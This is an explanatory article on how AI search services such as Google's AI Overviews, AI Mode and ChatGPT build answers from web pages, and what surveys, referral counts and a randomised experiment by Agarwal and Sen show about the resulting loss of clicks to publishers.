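# How AI search changes website traffic, and what publishers can do about it

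## How AI search turns web pages into answers

AI search is any service in which a language model, a program that generates text, answers a query using pages found on the web. Most people encounter it on Google, where a generated summary called an AI Overview often appears at the top of the results page. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational search in which a generated answer replaces the list of results. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can also search the web while answering. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

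The material for these answers comes from publishers. "Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web, from a newspaper to a hobby site. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses the same definition in its rules for Google, the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

### What publishers got from search engines

For about twenty-five years, publishers let search engines copy their pages and received visitors in return, usually without a contract. A program called a crawler fetched a site's pages automatically, and the search engine stored the copies in an index. When somebody typed a query, the search engine ranked the matching pages and showed the title, address and a line or two of text from each. The searcher had to click to read the rest. Those clicks gave publishers referrals, which are visits to a website through a link on another service.

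Recipe blogs earned advertising income from those visits, newspapers turned some of them into subscriptions, and shops made sales. Advertising is an important source of income for the pages that AI answers draw on. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that the overviews cited.

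The exchange worked because the few lines on the results page seldom told readers all they wanted to know. Simple facts were an exception, and even in 2010 someone looking up the capital of Peru had little reason to click. A generated answer can also remove the need to click for explanations, comparisons and instructions, which many publishers depend on. A commentator quoted by TIME (2026) warned that Google's latest changes would discourage creators who rely on search traffic, "millions of websites, maybe more". Not all sites are equally exposed, though. A summary can replace an article about lawnmowers, but people still have to buy the mower somewhere, so a shop may lose readers without losing many buyers.

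### One question, step by step

Google's guide for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Suppose someone types it, and a small gardening site has a good page on removing dandelions by hand.

Google's systems first determine whether to generate an answer. According to Xu and colleagues, Google's stated policy is to show an overview where it adds something to the ordinary results and confidence in its quality is high, and to withhold it on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. Google does not publish the thresholds, though full questions bring up overviews far more often than bare keywords do. Other AI products have a similar step. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG*, a guide for software developers, describes a setting that searches the web only when a prompt seems to need recent knowledge. If the system runs no search, the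 model answers from what it learned in training, and the gardening site cannot be cited in that answer, however good its page is.

If the model searches the web, it may split the question into several related queries and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, Google's examples are a search for good herbicides, another for ways to stop weeds before they grow, and a third for "remove weeds without chemicals". Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said in a podcast reported by Search Engine Journal that the system retrieves results for each query and combines them into one answer.

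Fan-out gives the gardening site a second way to appear in the answer. Its page might not rank for the question as typed but still rank near the top for "remove weeds without chemicals". This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google selects sources by a mechanism distinct from its ranking, but extra searches, each with its own top results, could produce the same pattern. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from outside Google.

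The next step is retrieval. To appear in the answer, a page must be in Google's index, be eligible to appear in ordinary results with a text snippet, and be included in the generative features under the site's settings. It must also rank well enough for one of the searches.

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026) gives the fullest account of the process described here. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026), by the trade journalist Barry Schwartz, quotes it at length. For an AI Overview, Google's systems check that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then pass snippets from them to the model. A 3,000-word gardening page may therefore contribute two sentences. Google tells site owners that they don't need to split their pages into small pieces for this step, because its systems can find the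 relevant part of a longer page.

The model then writes its answer from the retrieved text, so the answer depends heavily on what the search found. Soon after AI Overviews launched, a screenshot circulated of Google's reply to "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked that before, as Google (2024) later explained, and almost nothing serious had been written about it. The overview drew on and linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The link was accurate, and the problem was the material available to retrieve.

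The system adds citations last. Google says it writes the response from the pages it found and then links to pages that support it, a step Google calls corroboration. The system then chooses which of those links to show, and whether each appears as an icon beside a sentence, a card in a group, or an entry in a carousel that the reader has to open. Google weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. The gardening site might get a link right next to its advice, a link the reader has to tap to see, or no link at all if several other pages say much the same about dandelions.

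### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

These products differ in what they can displace. An AI Overview appears on the ordinary results page without being requested, and the searcher can scroll past it to the usual links. AI Mode doesn't show that list of links, so searchers reach websites mainly through the links inside the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT hasn't opened a results page at all, and establishing whether they would otherwise have searched on Google requires separate evidence.

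A site that is prominent in one AI search service may not be prominent in another. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and show different links for the same question. ChatGPT has its own search crawler, so a site that ranks first on Google can be missing from ChatGPT's answers if it blocks that crawler. The CMA treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as features of search, but puts the Gemini assistant and the tools that Google sells to developers in a separate group of "broader generative AI services".

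### Training, grounding and crawlers

AI systems use publishers' text in two ways, training and grounding. Training uses text to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, before anyone asks it a question. Fine-tuning is a later, narrower round of training. Grounding means fetching pages when someone asks a question and writing the answer from them, as in the lawn example. The commercial difference is large because a model can reproduce what it learned from a gardening page without any record of its source, so training alone brings the site no link or visit. Grounding can at least produce a citation.

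Most AI search involves both training and grounding, because a model trained on web text writes the grounded answer. Opting out of one does not opt a site out of the other. For example, according to a Google help page, the setting for withdrawing from AI Overviews and AI Mode has no effect on training.

AI companies use different programs to collect pages for different uses, and OpenAI separates them most clearly. GPTBot gathers text that may be used to train models, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question or request calls for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has separate crawlers for training and search, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

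Site owners address these programs by name in robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The file works only on programs that obey it. Google says its common crawlers always do. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because users initiate its requests. A site that blocks OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a navigational link. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so a publisher can't always tell from its server logs why a page was copied.

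Google's AI features are harder to separate from its ordinary search. Googlebot, its main search crawler, supplies the index that ordinary search, AI Overviews and AI Mode all use. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to stay out of the AI summaries therefore puts its ordinary search results at risk too. Google also runs fetchers, which typically make one request for one user. It lists Google-Agent, which browses sites and carries out tasks for people, as one of these. Such a fetch can look like a visit in a site's records, but no person sees the page or its advertisements.

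### Counting clicks

An organic click takes a user from a results page to an outside website through a link that is not an advertisement. The click-through rate of a link or results page is the share of its showings that lead to a click. A zero-click search ends without an organic click. An AI impression is one showing of a link to a site inside a generated answer, whether or not anyone clicks it.

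In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 people search for help with a weedy lawn. The gardening site's ordinary link appears every time. An AI Overview appears 500 times and cites the site 200 times. Of the 1,000 people, 400 make one organic click each, to this site or another, 50 click only on an advertisement, and 550 click on nothing.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate of the results page | 400 organic clicks / 1,000 searches | 40% |
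| Zero-click searches | (50 + 550) / 1,000 searches | 60% |
| Click-through rate of the site's ordinary link | 60 clicks / 1,000 showings | 6% |
| AI impressions of the site | citations shown | 200 |
| Click-through rate of the site's citations | 4 clicks / 200 AI impressions | 2% |

Suppose a site's ordinary search link appears 1,000 times and gets 60 clicks, a click-through rate of 6%, while its citations in AI answers appear 200 times and get four clicks. The combined rate is 64 out of 1,200, or 5.3%, which is lower than 6% even if the four citation clicks are all extra visits. A falling click-through rate is therefore weak evidence of falling traffic when the count includes AI impressions. A search without a click also doesn't always mean a publisher lost a visit, since people may rephrase their query, give up, or find what they need in an ordinary snippet.

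Google began giving some British site owners figures on AI impressions in June 2026. It now also advises owners in its guide to watch their impression share, which is the percentage of generated answers on a topic that link to their site. In the example, 200 of 500 answers (40%) linked to the site, and those links brought it four visits.

### From featured snippets to the present results page

Google answered questions on its own results page well before it used language models to do so. Featured snippets, which date from the 2010s, quote a passage, normally from one web page, above the other results with a link. AI Overviews, which launched in the United States in May 2024, replaced the quoted passage with new prose drawn from several sites. They spread from seven countries that year to 229 countries and territories in 2025.

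Google launched AI Mode as an experiment in March 2025. It opened the feature to everyone in the United States that May, as the search consultant Aleyda Solis noted in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*.

On 19 May 2026, in *A new era for AI Search*, Google announced changes that brought AI Overviews and AI Mode closer together. A new search box expands to fit long questions and accepts images, files and videos. A follow-up question typed under an AI Overview now opens a conversation in AI Mode that keeps the earlier context. Google also announced "information agents", initially for paying subscribers, which watch blogs, news sites and other sources in the background and send the user a written update. These agents can bring a publisher's work to a reader who hasn't typed a new query or seen a results page.

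Google has kept changing the page since. At the end of August, some overviews on desktop computers began to open at full length, without users having to press "Show more" (Kerns, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, 2026). By 11 November, overviews opened this way for all searches for definitions (Schwartz, *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, 2026). A longer overview pushes the ordinary links further down. In October, however, Google placed links higher inside its AI answers and enlarged the carousels for sites that a user has marked as preferred (Southern, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, 2026).

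At the end of November 2026, a search that triggers an overview typically shows it at or near the top, with links inside it and the ordinary results below. Google is still changing how users get from there to AI Mode. In mid-November it was testing a version without the AI Mode tab or the box for follow-up questions, as Schwartz reported in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (2026). Later that month it turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between AI Mode and ordinary search, according to his *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (2026). Also in November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen became the default model in AI Mode and took over the hardest AI Overview questions, according to Southern's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026). Click figures from the spring of 2026 or earlier therefore come from a page with a different layout and an older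 model.

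## Surveys of AI use and counts of the visits it sends

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults for the report in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, and 49% said they "ever use" a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The figure for August 2024 was 33%, but Pew then asked whether people had "ever used" one, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The older wording includes anyone who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change in wording probably hides some growth.

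Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots. Of all adults, 42% use them for this, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. About half of adults under 50 use them to search for information, as do 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those 65 and over. The daily figure covers every use, including drafting emails and making pictures, so the share of Americans who look things up with a chatbot each day may be less than a quarter.

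More people encounter AI on the search results page. In the same survey, when asked whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% of respondents said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure.

News is a smaller part of chatbot use. The *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), reports that 10% use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and the trade publication Press Gazette noted no rise in Britain or the United States.

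Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest stories, 34% ask for summaries and 33% check whether a source is reliable. A summary can replace a visit to a news site, but someone who asks a follow-up question may have just read an article.

### What survey answers leave out

Small changes in wording can change these results a lot. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, a total of 25%. When Pew offered only yes or no in 2026, 13% said yes. The difference is probably because many people who rarely do something answer "no" when asked if they do it. Chatbot use for news is unlikely to have halved in a year when overall chatbot use was growing.

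People also misjudge their own habits. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute survey said they always or often click through to the original source. If they clicked in only half their sessions and used chatbots as much as everyone else, at least 21% of sessions would produce a visit.

Browsing records show far fewer visits. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked desktop browsing in American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They found a recorded visit to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it. The survey and the browsing records don't cover the same people, and questions about news may prompt more clicking than requests for help with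 a spreadsheet. Still, the gap is so wide that the survey probably overstates clicking somewhat.

Using a chatbot also doesn't prove that it replaced a search. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn’t Replacing Google, It’s Layering On Top* reports data for March to May 2026 from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. Of ChatGPT's 494 million users, 461 million also used Google (93%, though the article gives 95%). That rules out a mass departure from Google, but people who use both may still search less than before, as some households in the study by Shi and colleagues did after they started using ChatGPT.

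### Visits from ChatGPT and from Google

Adam Fry of OpenAI put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly one-fifth of Google's search volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). The count includes only questions that ChatGPT searches the web to answer. Shi and colleagues note that the published claim gave no source for Google's volume.

ChatGPT's share of visits is much smaller. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, publishes the share of referrals that each search engine, chatbot or similar service sends. TechnologyChecker's *Search Engine Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) uses this data to put Google's share at 90.51% in September 2026 and ChatGPT's at 0.39%. If ChatGPT does run a fifth as many searches as Google, then by these figures it sends about one forty-sixth as many visits per search.

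Other measurements also put ChatGPT, or AI as a whole, far behind. Aleyda Solis examined April 2026 traffic to 40 leading American sites in travel, finance, property and retail. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) drew directly on the analytics accounts of 973 online shops.

| Sites and period | From search | From AI | Search visits per AI visit |
|---|---|---|---|
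| Sites on Cloudflare, September 2026 (TechnologyChecker) | Google, 90.51% of referrals | ChatGPT, 0.39% | about 230 |
| News sites on Cloudflare, July to September 2026 (TechnologyChecker) | Google, 93.42% of referrals | ChatGPT, 0.09% | about 1,000 |
| 40 US sites, April 2026 (Aleyda Solis) | All organic search, 20.45% of visits | All AI, 0.19% | about 110 |
| 973 shops, February to August 2025 (Kaiser and Schulze) | All organic search, 1,427 million visits | ChatGPT, 4.1 million | about 340 |

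Some kinds of site are exceptions to these averages. Anthropic's Claude sent 3.67% of referrals to computer and electronics sites in the third quarter of 2026, more than DuckDuckGo and TikTok did. Home and garden sites received an average of 10.6 page views per article from chatbots between January 2024 and February 2026, according to Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026). That was the highest figure for any kind of site, and more than double the 4.8 for news. At that rate, a gardening site with 500 articles would have received only about 5,300 page views from chatbots over that period.

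The numbers are low partly because most ChatGPT answers contain no source links. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found citations in the answers to about 6.8% of American ChatGPT prompts in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. The rate was about 23% for travel and hospitality and under 4% for professional services.

OpenAI can considerably change the number of visits ChatGPT sends by redesigning its links. On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began turning brand names in its answers into prominent links. Referrals rose 157% overnight, according to *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026). Most of the new visits went to companies' homepages, and the homepage share of ChatGPT's referrals rose from 26–29% to about 62%. This may do little for the publishers whose articles inform the answers. For example, ChatGPT could use a publisher's review to recommend a lawnmower,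 and the reader would then click through to the manufacturer.

### Whether chatbots can replace lost search visits

Chatbots have not so far made up for the traffic publishers have lost from Google Search. Chartbeat, which measures readership for publishers, found that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of total page views. Chartbeat's network averaged 7.19 billion page views a week in 2025, so chatbots accounted for fewer than 72 million a week.

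Even if all 72 million were new, a 34% fall in Google Search traffic would cancel them out as long as Google had supplied at least 3% of page views before the fall, since 34% of 3% is just over 1%. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that chatbot traffic "isn't close to offsetting" the decline, based on Chartbeat's data.

Older Similarweb figures for news sites, reported by MediaPost, allow a more direct comparison of gains and losses. Organic visits fell by over 600 million, from a peak of more than 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion. ChatGPT's referrals to news publishers rose from under one million in January to May 2024 to more than 25 million in the same months of 2025. That gain of about 24 million is 4% of the loss. The organic figures are probably monthly, though, in which case the comparable gain is about five million ChatGPT visits a month,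 or less than 1% of the loss.

ChatGPT's share of referrals would have to keep growing at its recent pace for about three years to make up for a 10% fall in Google's referrals. On Cloudflare's September figures, offsetting that fall would take another nine percentage points from ChatGPT, which would bring it to 24 times its present share. That share roughly doubled between January and September 2026.

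It is hard to say whether that pace will last. ChatGPT's share on Cloudflare reached 0.91% in July but had fallen by more than half by September. Greater use of chatbots doesn't necessarily send more visits to other sites. Similarweb found that American visits to AI platforms grew by 28.6% between January 2025 and January 2026, while the platforms' referrals to outside sites stayed flat. The link redesign in May increased referrals more in a day than that year of growth in use did.

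### Why some chatbot visits look "direct"

All these counts miss some visits. When someone follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site a referrer, which names the site the person came from. Some apps and links don't pass one on, so analytics software usually records the visit as "direct", as if the reader had typed the address.

ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing a referrer to at least one website in October 2026. *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) covers the site of SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools. ChatGPT also adds a tag with its name to the addresses it links to, so the company could still count visits that arrived without a referrer. In the week starting 13 September, 149 of 274 tagged visits carried a referrer. In the week starting 18 October, three of 601 did. Cloudflare relies on the referrer, and its figure for ChatGPT fell to 0.17% of referrals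 that month while visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's site were rising.

The September figures in the table are therefore probably too low as well. If half of ChatGPT's visits lacked a referrer everywhere, as they did on SEOmator's site, its true share would have been about 0.8%, still less than one-hundredth of Google's.

A reader may also see a site's name in a chatbot's answer and visit the next day by typing in the address or searching on Google. No tag can connect that visit to the chatbot. Chartbeat found that page views without referrer data, excluding ordinary direct visits, rose from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. It attributes these page views to emails, apps and private messages. Chatbots may account for some of the rise, but the data can't show how much.

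### Pages fetched for each visit sent

Publishers often judge AI companies by the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visit its services send back. A ratio of 100 means 100 pages fetched per visit. SEOmator took these values from Cloudflare's data:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
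| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | no referrals counted |

Microsoft's ratio in October was 39. These ratios change so much from month to month that old ones are nearly useless. In Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, Anthropic's ratio was 286,000 in January 2025 and 38,000 that July. Anthropic said it could not confirm Cloudflare's numbers and that its new web search feature was sending sites more visitors (Dataconomy, 2025).

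The ratio is a poor measure of how AI search affects publishers, mainly because it includes crawling for training, which brings no visits by itself. In October, training made up 43.8% of requests from AI crawlers on Cloudflare's network, and another 39.2% had mixed purposes. Only 15.5% were for search or a user's immediate request. If OpenAI's crawlers had the same mix, about 121 of the 782 pages they fetched for each visit OpenAI sent would have been for answering questions.

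Changes in the ratio are just as easy to misread. OpenAI's more than doubled between September and October, mostly because the referrers disappeared. Perplexity's rose because its crawling grew much faster than the visits it sent. Google's low figure includes clicks on its ordinary results, so it is a poor measure of AI Overviews. Total crawling, whatever its purpose, still matters to publishers worried about server costs.

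### What a chatbot visitor is worth

A small number of visits could still matter if the visitors spent more. Kaiser and Schulze collect figures that several marketing and software companies published in 2025. Seer Interactive reported that 15.9% of ChatGPT visitors converted, meaning they took the action the site wanted, such as buying, compared with 1.8% of visitors from organic search. ThoughtMetric reported 6.7% and 3.9% for the same two groups across 100 websites, and Semrush valued a chatbot visit at 4.4 times a search visit. Adobe, however, found that chatbot visitors were 9% less likely to convert than visitors from other sources. Most of these companies sell services or software to businesses that want to be found online, and Seer's figures come from a single in-depth study.

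Kaiser and Schulze's own evidence is much broader and less favorable to ChatGPT. Across the 973 shops, they compared visitors to the same site on the same type of device in the same month. Visitors from organic search were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. The difference was no longer statistically significant in five of their checks, and in a sixth it reversed but was not significant, so ChatGPT's visitors are probably about as likely to buy as those from organic search, or perhaps slightly less likely. They did clearly better than visitors from paid social media advertising. The conversion rate of ChatGPT's visitors also rose during the study, although their average order shrank.

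In the University of Hamburg's *ChatGPT redirects to e-commerce websites*, ChatGPT brought the shops about $1.47 per visit and organic search about $1.82, before any adjustment. The study credits each sale to the last link the buyer followed, so ChatGPT gets no credit when someone chooses a product there and later buys it through Google. According to the paper, Kaiser also works for Grips Intelligence, the company that supplied the data.

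These results are for shops, so they don't establish whether chatbot visitors are more likely to subscribe to a newspaper. Page views matter more for sites that depend on advertising, and ChatGPT's visitors viewed fewer pages than those from organic search. That may have changed since the study ended in August 2025. After the link redesign in May 2026, page views per ChatGPT visit rose by 24% and time on site by 11%, according to Similarweb data reported by Search Engine Roundtable. But most of those visits now land on homepages, so the increase may partly reflect people clicking through to the page they wanted.

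## A randomised experiment that hid AI Overviews

Visit counts can't show how many more people would have come to a site if Google had shown no AI Overview. Comparing searches with and without an overview is not much better, because Google chooses which questions get one, and some questions lead to few clicks on any results page. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by removing overviews for some people at random, so the groups should otherwise have been alike.

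Saharsh Agarwal (Indian School of Business) and Ananya Sen (Carnegie Mellon University) followed 1,065 American adults who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each took part for two weeks in January and February 2026. When Google showed an overview, people made about 38% fewer organic clicks than people who made similar searches without one. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with Google than people who didn't.

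### How the experiment worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to PPC Land, a trade news site about online advertising, 3,710 people started the screening. To qualify, they had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history for the previous 20 days also had to show at least ten visits to Google, 25 different websites and ten active days, which screened out people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. The researchers also dropped 19 people who rated search results for Google as a job.

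Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, the results and their clicks. The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

People may behave differently if they know what an experiment is about, but few participants seem to have guessed. Over 95% of the first two groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, and pages took about two seconds to load in both groups. According to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion article by a discussant of the paper, Sen said only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews.

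Agarwal and Sen also registered their plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) the day before recruitment began. The plan listed the outcomes they would measure and several of the subgroups they would compare, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. They fell well short of their target of about 1,500 participants, but every group had more than twice the 125 people they had calculated would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

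### Clicks with and without an overview

The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% triggered an overview. The extension recorded when Google sent an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare searches that triggered one in both groups. A 17 June 2026 revision of the paper uses 68,089 searches and gives slightly different figures.

| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it |
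|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April version | 0.38 | 0.61 | down 38% |
| Organic clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 | down 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, April version | 72% | 54% | up 33% |
| Zero-click searches, June revision | 73% | 54% | up 34.5% |

These clicks include those on citations inside the overview, so the fall already allows for any visits the citations bring.

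A 38% fall in clicks when overviews appear is the same as a rise of about 61% when they are hidden. The difference is 0.23 clicks per search, which is 38% of the 0.61 clicks without overviews and about 61% of the 0.38 clicks with them. On the revised figures, the fall is 39.8% and the rise is 66%. Accounts of the study also mention a rise of 88%, which applies only when the overview was at the top of the page.

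AI Overviews mostly affect whether people leave Google at all. Searches with at least one organic click averaged about 1.3 or 1.4 clicks in both groups, so people who left Google opened about as many pages with Overviews as without them.

The extension changed nothing on searches that triggered no overview, so the two groups should have behaved alike on them. They made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers later swapped the two groups' settings for the roughly 60% of people who kept the extension after the first two weeks. Clicks rose among people whose overviews were now hidden and fell among those who could see them again.

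Clicks on advertisements hardly changed, averaging 0.02 per search in both groups on searches with an overview. Google therefore seems to have kept its advertising clicks while other sites lost visits. But ad clicks are so rare that the experiment could have missed a small change.

A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, produced a similar result with 1,100 participants. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, according to *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026). The nearest equivalent in Agarwal and Sen's data is the share of all searches, including those that triggered no overview, that led to an organic click. That share was 40% with overviews and 50% without them.

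### Which clicks disappear

Google put the overview above everything else on the page in more than 80% of cases. For those searches, hiding it raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, the 88% rise mentioned above. When the overview was lower down, organic clicks were about the same, at 0.68 per search with it and 0.69 without.

It is unclear whether moving overviews down the page would protect publishers, because Google decides where each one goes. It may choose a lower position when people mostly want a particular website, and those searchers might click through wherever the overview was. Only an experiment that moved overviews at random could separate the effect of position from the effect of the question.

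The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search when an overview appeared at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. This drop accounts for about two-fifths of all the clicks lost on these searches. The second and third results had the next largest losses.

The share of searches that triggered an overview also varied by type of query. In the June revision, 71% of searches were informational, meaning the person wanted to learn something, such as how to remove dandelions. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that 53% of these triggered an overview. The rate was 15% for navigational queries, where people want a particular site, and 6% for transactional ones, where they want to do something such as buy a lawnmower.

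Hiding the overview raised clicks by 0.26 per informational search and had no measurable effect on the other two kinds of search. By these percentages, however, the sample contained only about 500 transactional searches with an overview, too few to rule out a moderate loss of clicks. Still, the gardening site with a page about dandelions is much more exposed than the shop that sells mowers, because its readers' questions bring up overviews much more often.

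Differences between groups of people were less clear. Men and women responded about equally. Hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among people over the median age of 37 and 0.18 among younger people. It added 0.28 among those comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. Both differences were barely statistically significant and were among five such comparisons, so they could easily be smaller or absent in another sample.

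### From one query to total traffic

The 38% fall applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, clicks fall by about 15%. Of every 100 searches, 42 trigger an overview. Those 42 produce 25.6 organic clicks (42 × 0.61) without the overviews and 16.0 (42 × 0.38) with them. The other 58 produce 36.5 (58 × 0.63) either way, so the total falls from 62.2 clicks to 52.5.

The loss grows as Google shows overviews on more searches:

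| Share of searches with an overview | Clicks per 100 searches without overviews | Clicks per 100 searches with overviews | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 62.2 | 52.5 | about 15% |
| 60% | 61.8 | 48.0 | about 22% |

The second row assumes that overviews would reduce clicks as much on newly covered queries as on queries that already have them. This is plausible if Google adds overviews mainly to informational queries, nearly half of which had none in the experiment. But Google presumably had reasons for leaving those queries out, and an overview that answers a question poorly may prevent fewer clicks.

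Two other analyses of the data give similar estimates of the present effect. In one, which compares all searches in the two groups, there were 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of 19%. That figure is probably a little high, because it includes a chance difference between the groups on searches that triggered no overview.

The other method is to count clicks per person. Over two weeks, people with overviews made about 51 organic clicks each. People without them made 7.6 more on the affected queries alone, which implies that overviews reduced organic clicks by about 13%. The margin of error is wide, from about 7% to 18%, so 15% is a reasonable but imprecise central figure.

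Clicks per person were lower with overviews, even though that count includes clicks from any extra searches that overviews may have prompted by making Google more useful. The group without overviews searched slightly less, by about five searches from an average of 98, but the margin of error was about 17 searches in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a modest increase in searching because of overviews.

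A publisher can roughly estimate its loss by multiplying 38% by the share of its Google clicks that would come from searches with an overview. If that share is 80% for the gardening site, it loses about 30% of its clicks from Google. A shop with a share of 10% loses about 4%. Particular sites may differ a lot from the average. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated that search referrals to Wikipedia fell by only about 5%, as reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

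Chartbeat measured a 34% fall in page views from Google Search during 2025, more than twice the average effect in the experiment. Overviews had also begun appearing before 2025, so the starting figure already reflected part of their effect. Publishers on Chartbeat's network may depend more than most on informational queries, but overviews are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Whether the lost clicks were worth having

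Losing visits would matter less if those visits had been worthless. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, has said that AI Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and leaves almost at once. Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not released data to support this.

The June revision tests the idea with three measures: how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page (a bounce), and how long they stayed. None of these differed measurably between the groups. With or without overviews, people went back to the results after about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab, and roughly 18% of visits were bounces.

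That rules out the strong form of Google's explanation. For every 100 searches that triggered an overview, people made 62 clicks without overviews and 37 with them, so an overview would have prevented about 25 of the 62. If all 25 had been bounces, and the other 37 had bounced at the usual rate of 18%, the bounce rate without overviews would have been 51%. If half of the 25 had been bounces, it would have been 31%.

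Smaller differences are harder to rule out. If the 25 extra visits had a bounce rate of 28%, the average would have risen only to 22%, and a four-point gap might be hard to detect in a sample of this size. For a site that earns money from advertising, a visit of the same length is probably worth about the same. The result is less informative for a shop or a newspaper that relies on subscribers, because the extension could not track purchases or subscriptions.

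Google may also mean something else by quality. *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) presented better clicks as a benefit of Google's AI features. Citations inside the overviews could be sending especially interested readers, even if the ordinary results aren't. Sen acknowledged this possibility in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, but said the experiment recorded too few clicks on these citations to test it.

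People seldom click the citations in AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found that citations supplied about 8% of clicks on searches with an overview, or roughly three clicks for every 100 overviews. Each of those three would have to be worth more than nine ordinary clicks to make up for the lost visits. These clicks also go to the sites the overview cites, which may not be the sites that lost visitors.

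### What searchers got in return

If overviews save people time, they might make search better even though publishers lose out. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked participants to rate Google from one to five. In both groups, average scores were about four for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Over 90% of the people asked responded, and they had already been paid.

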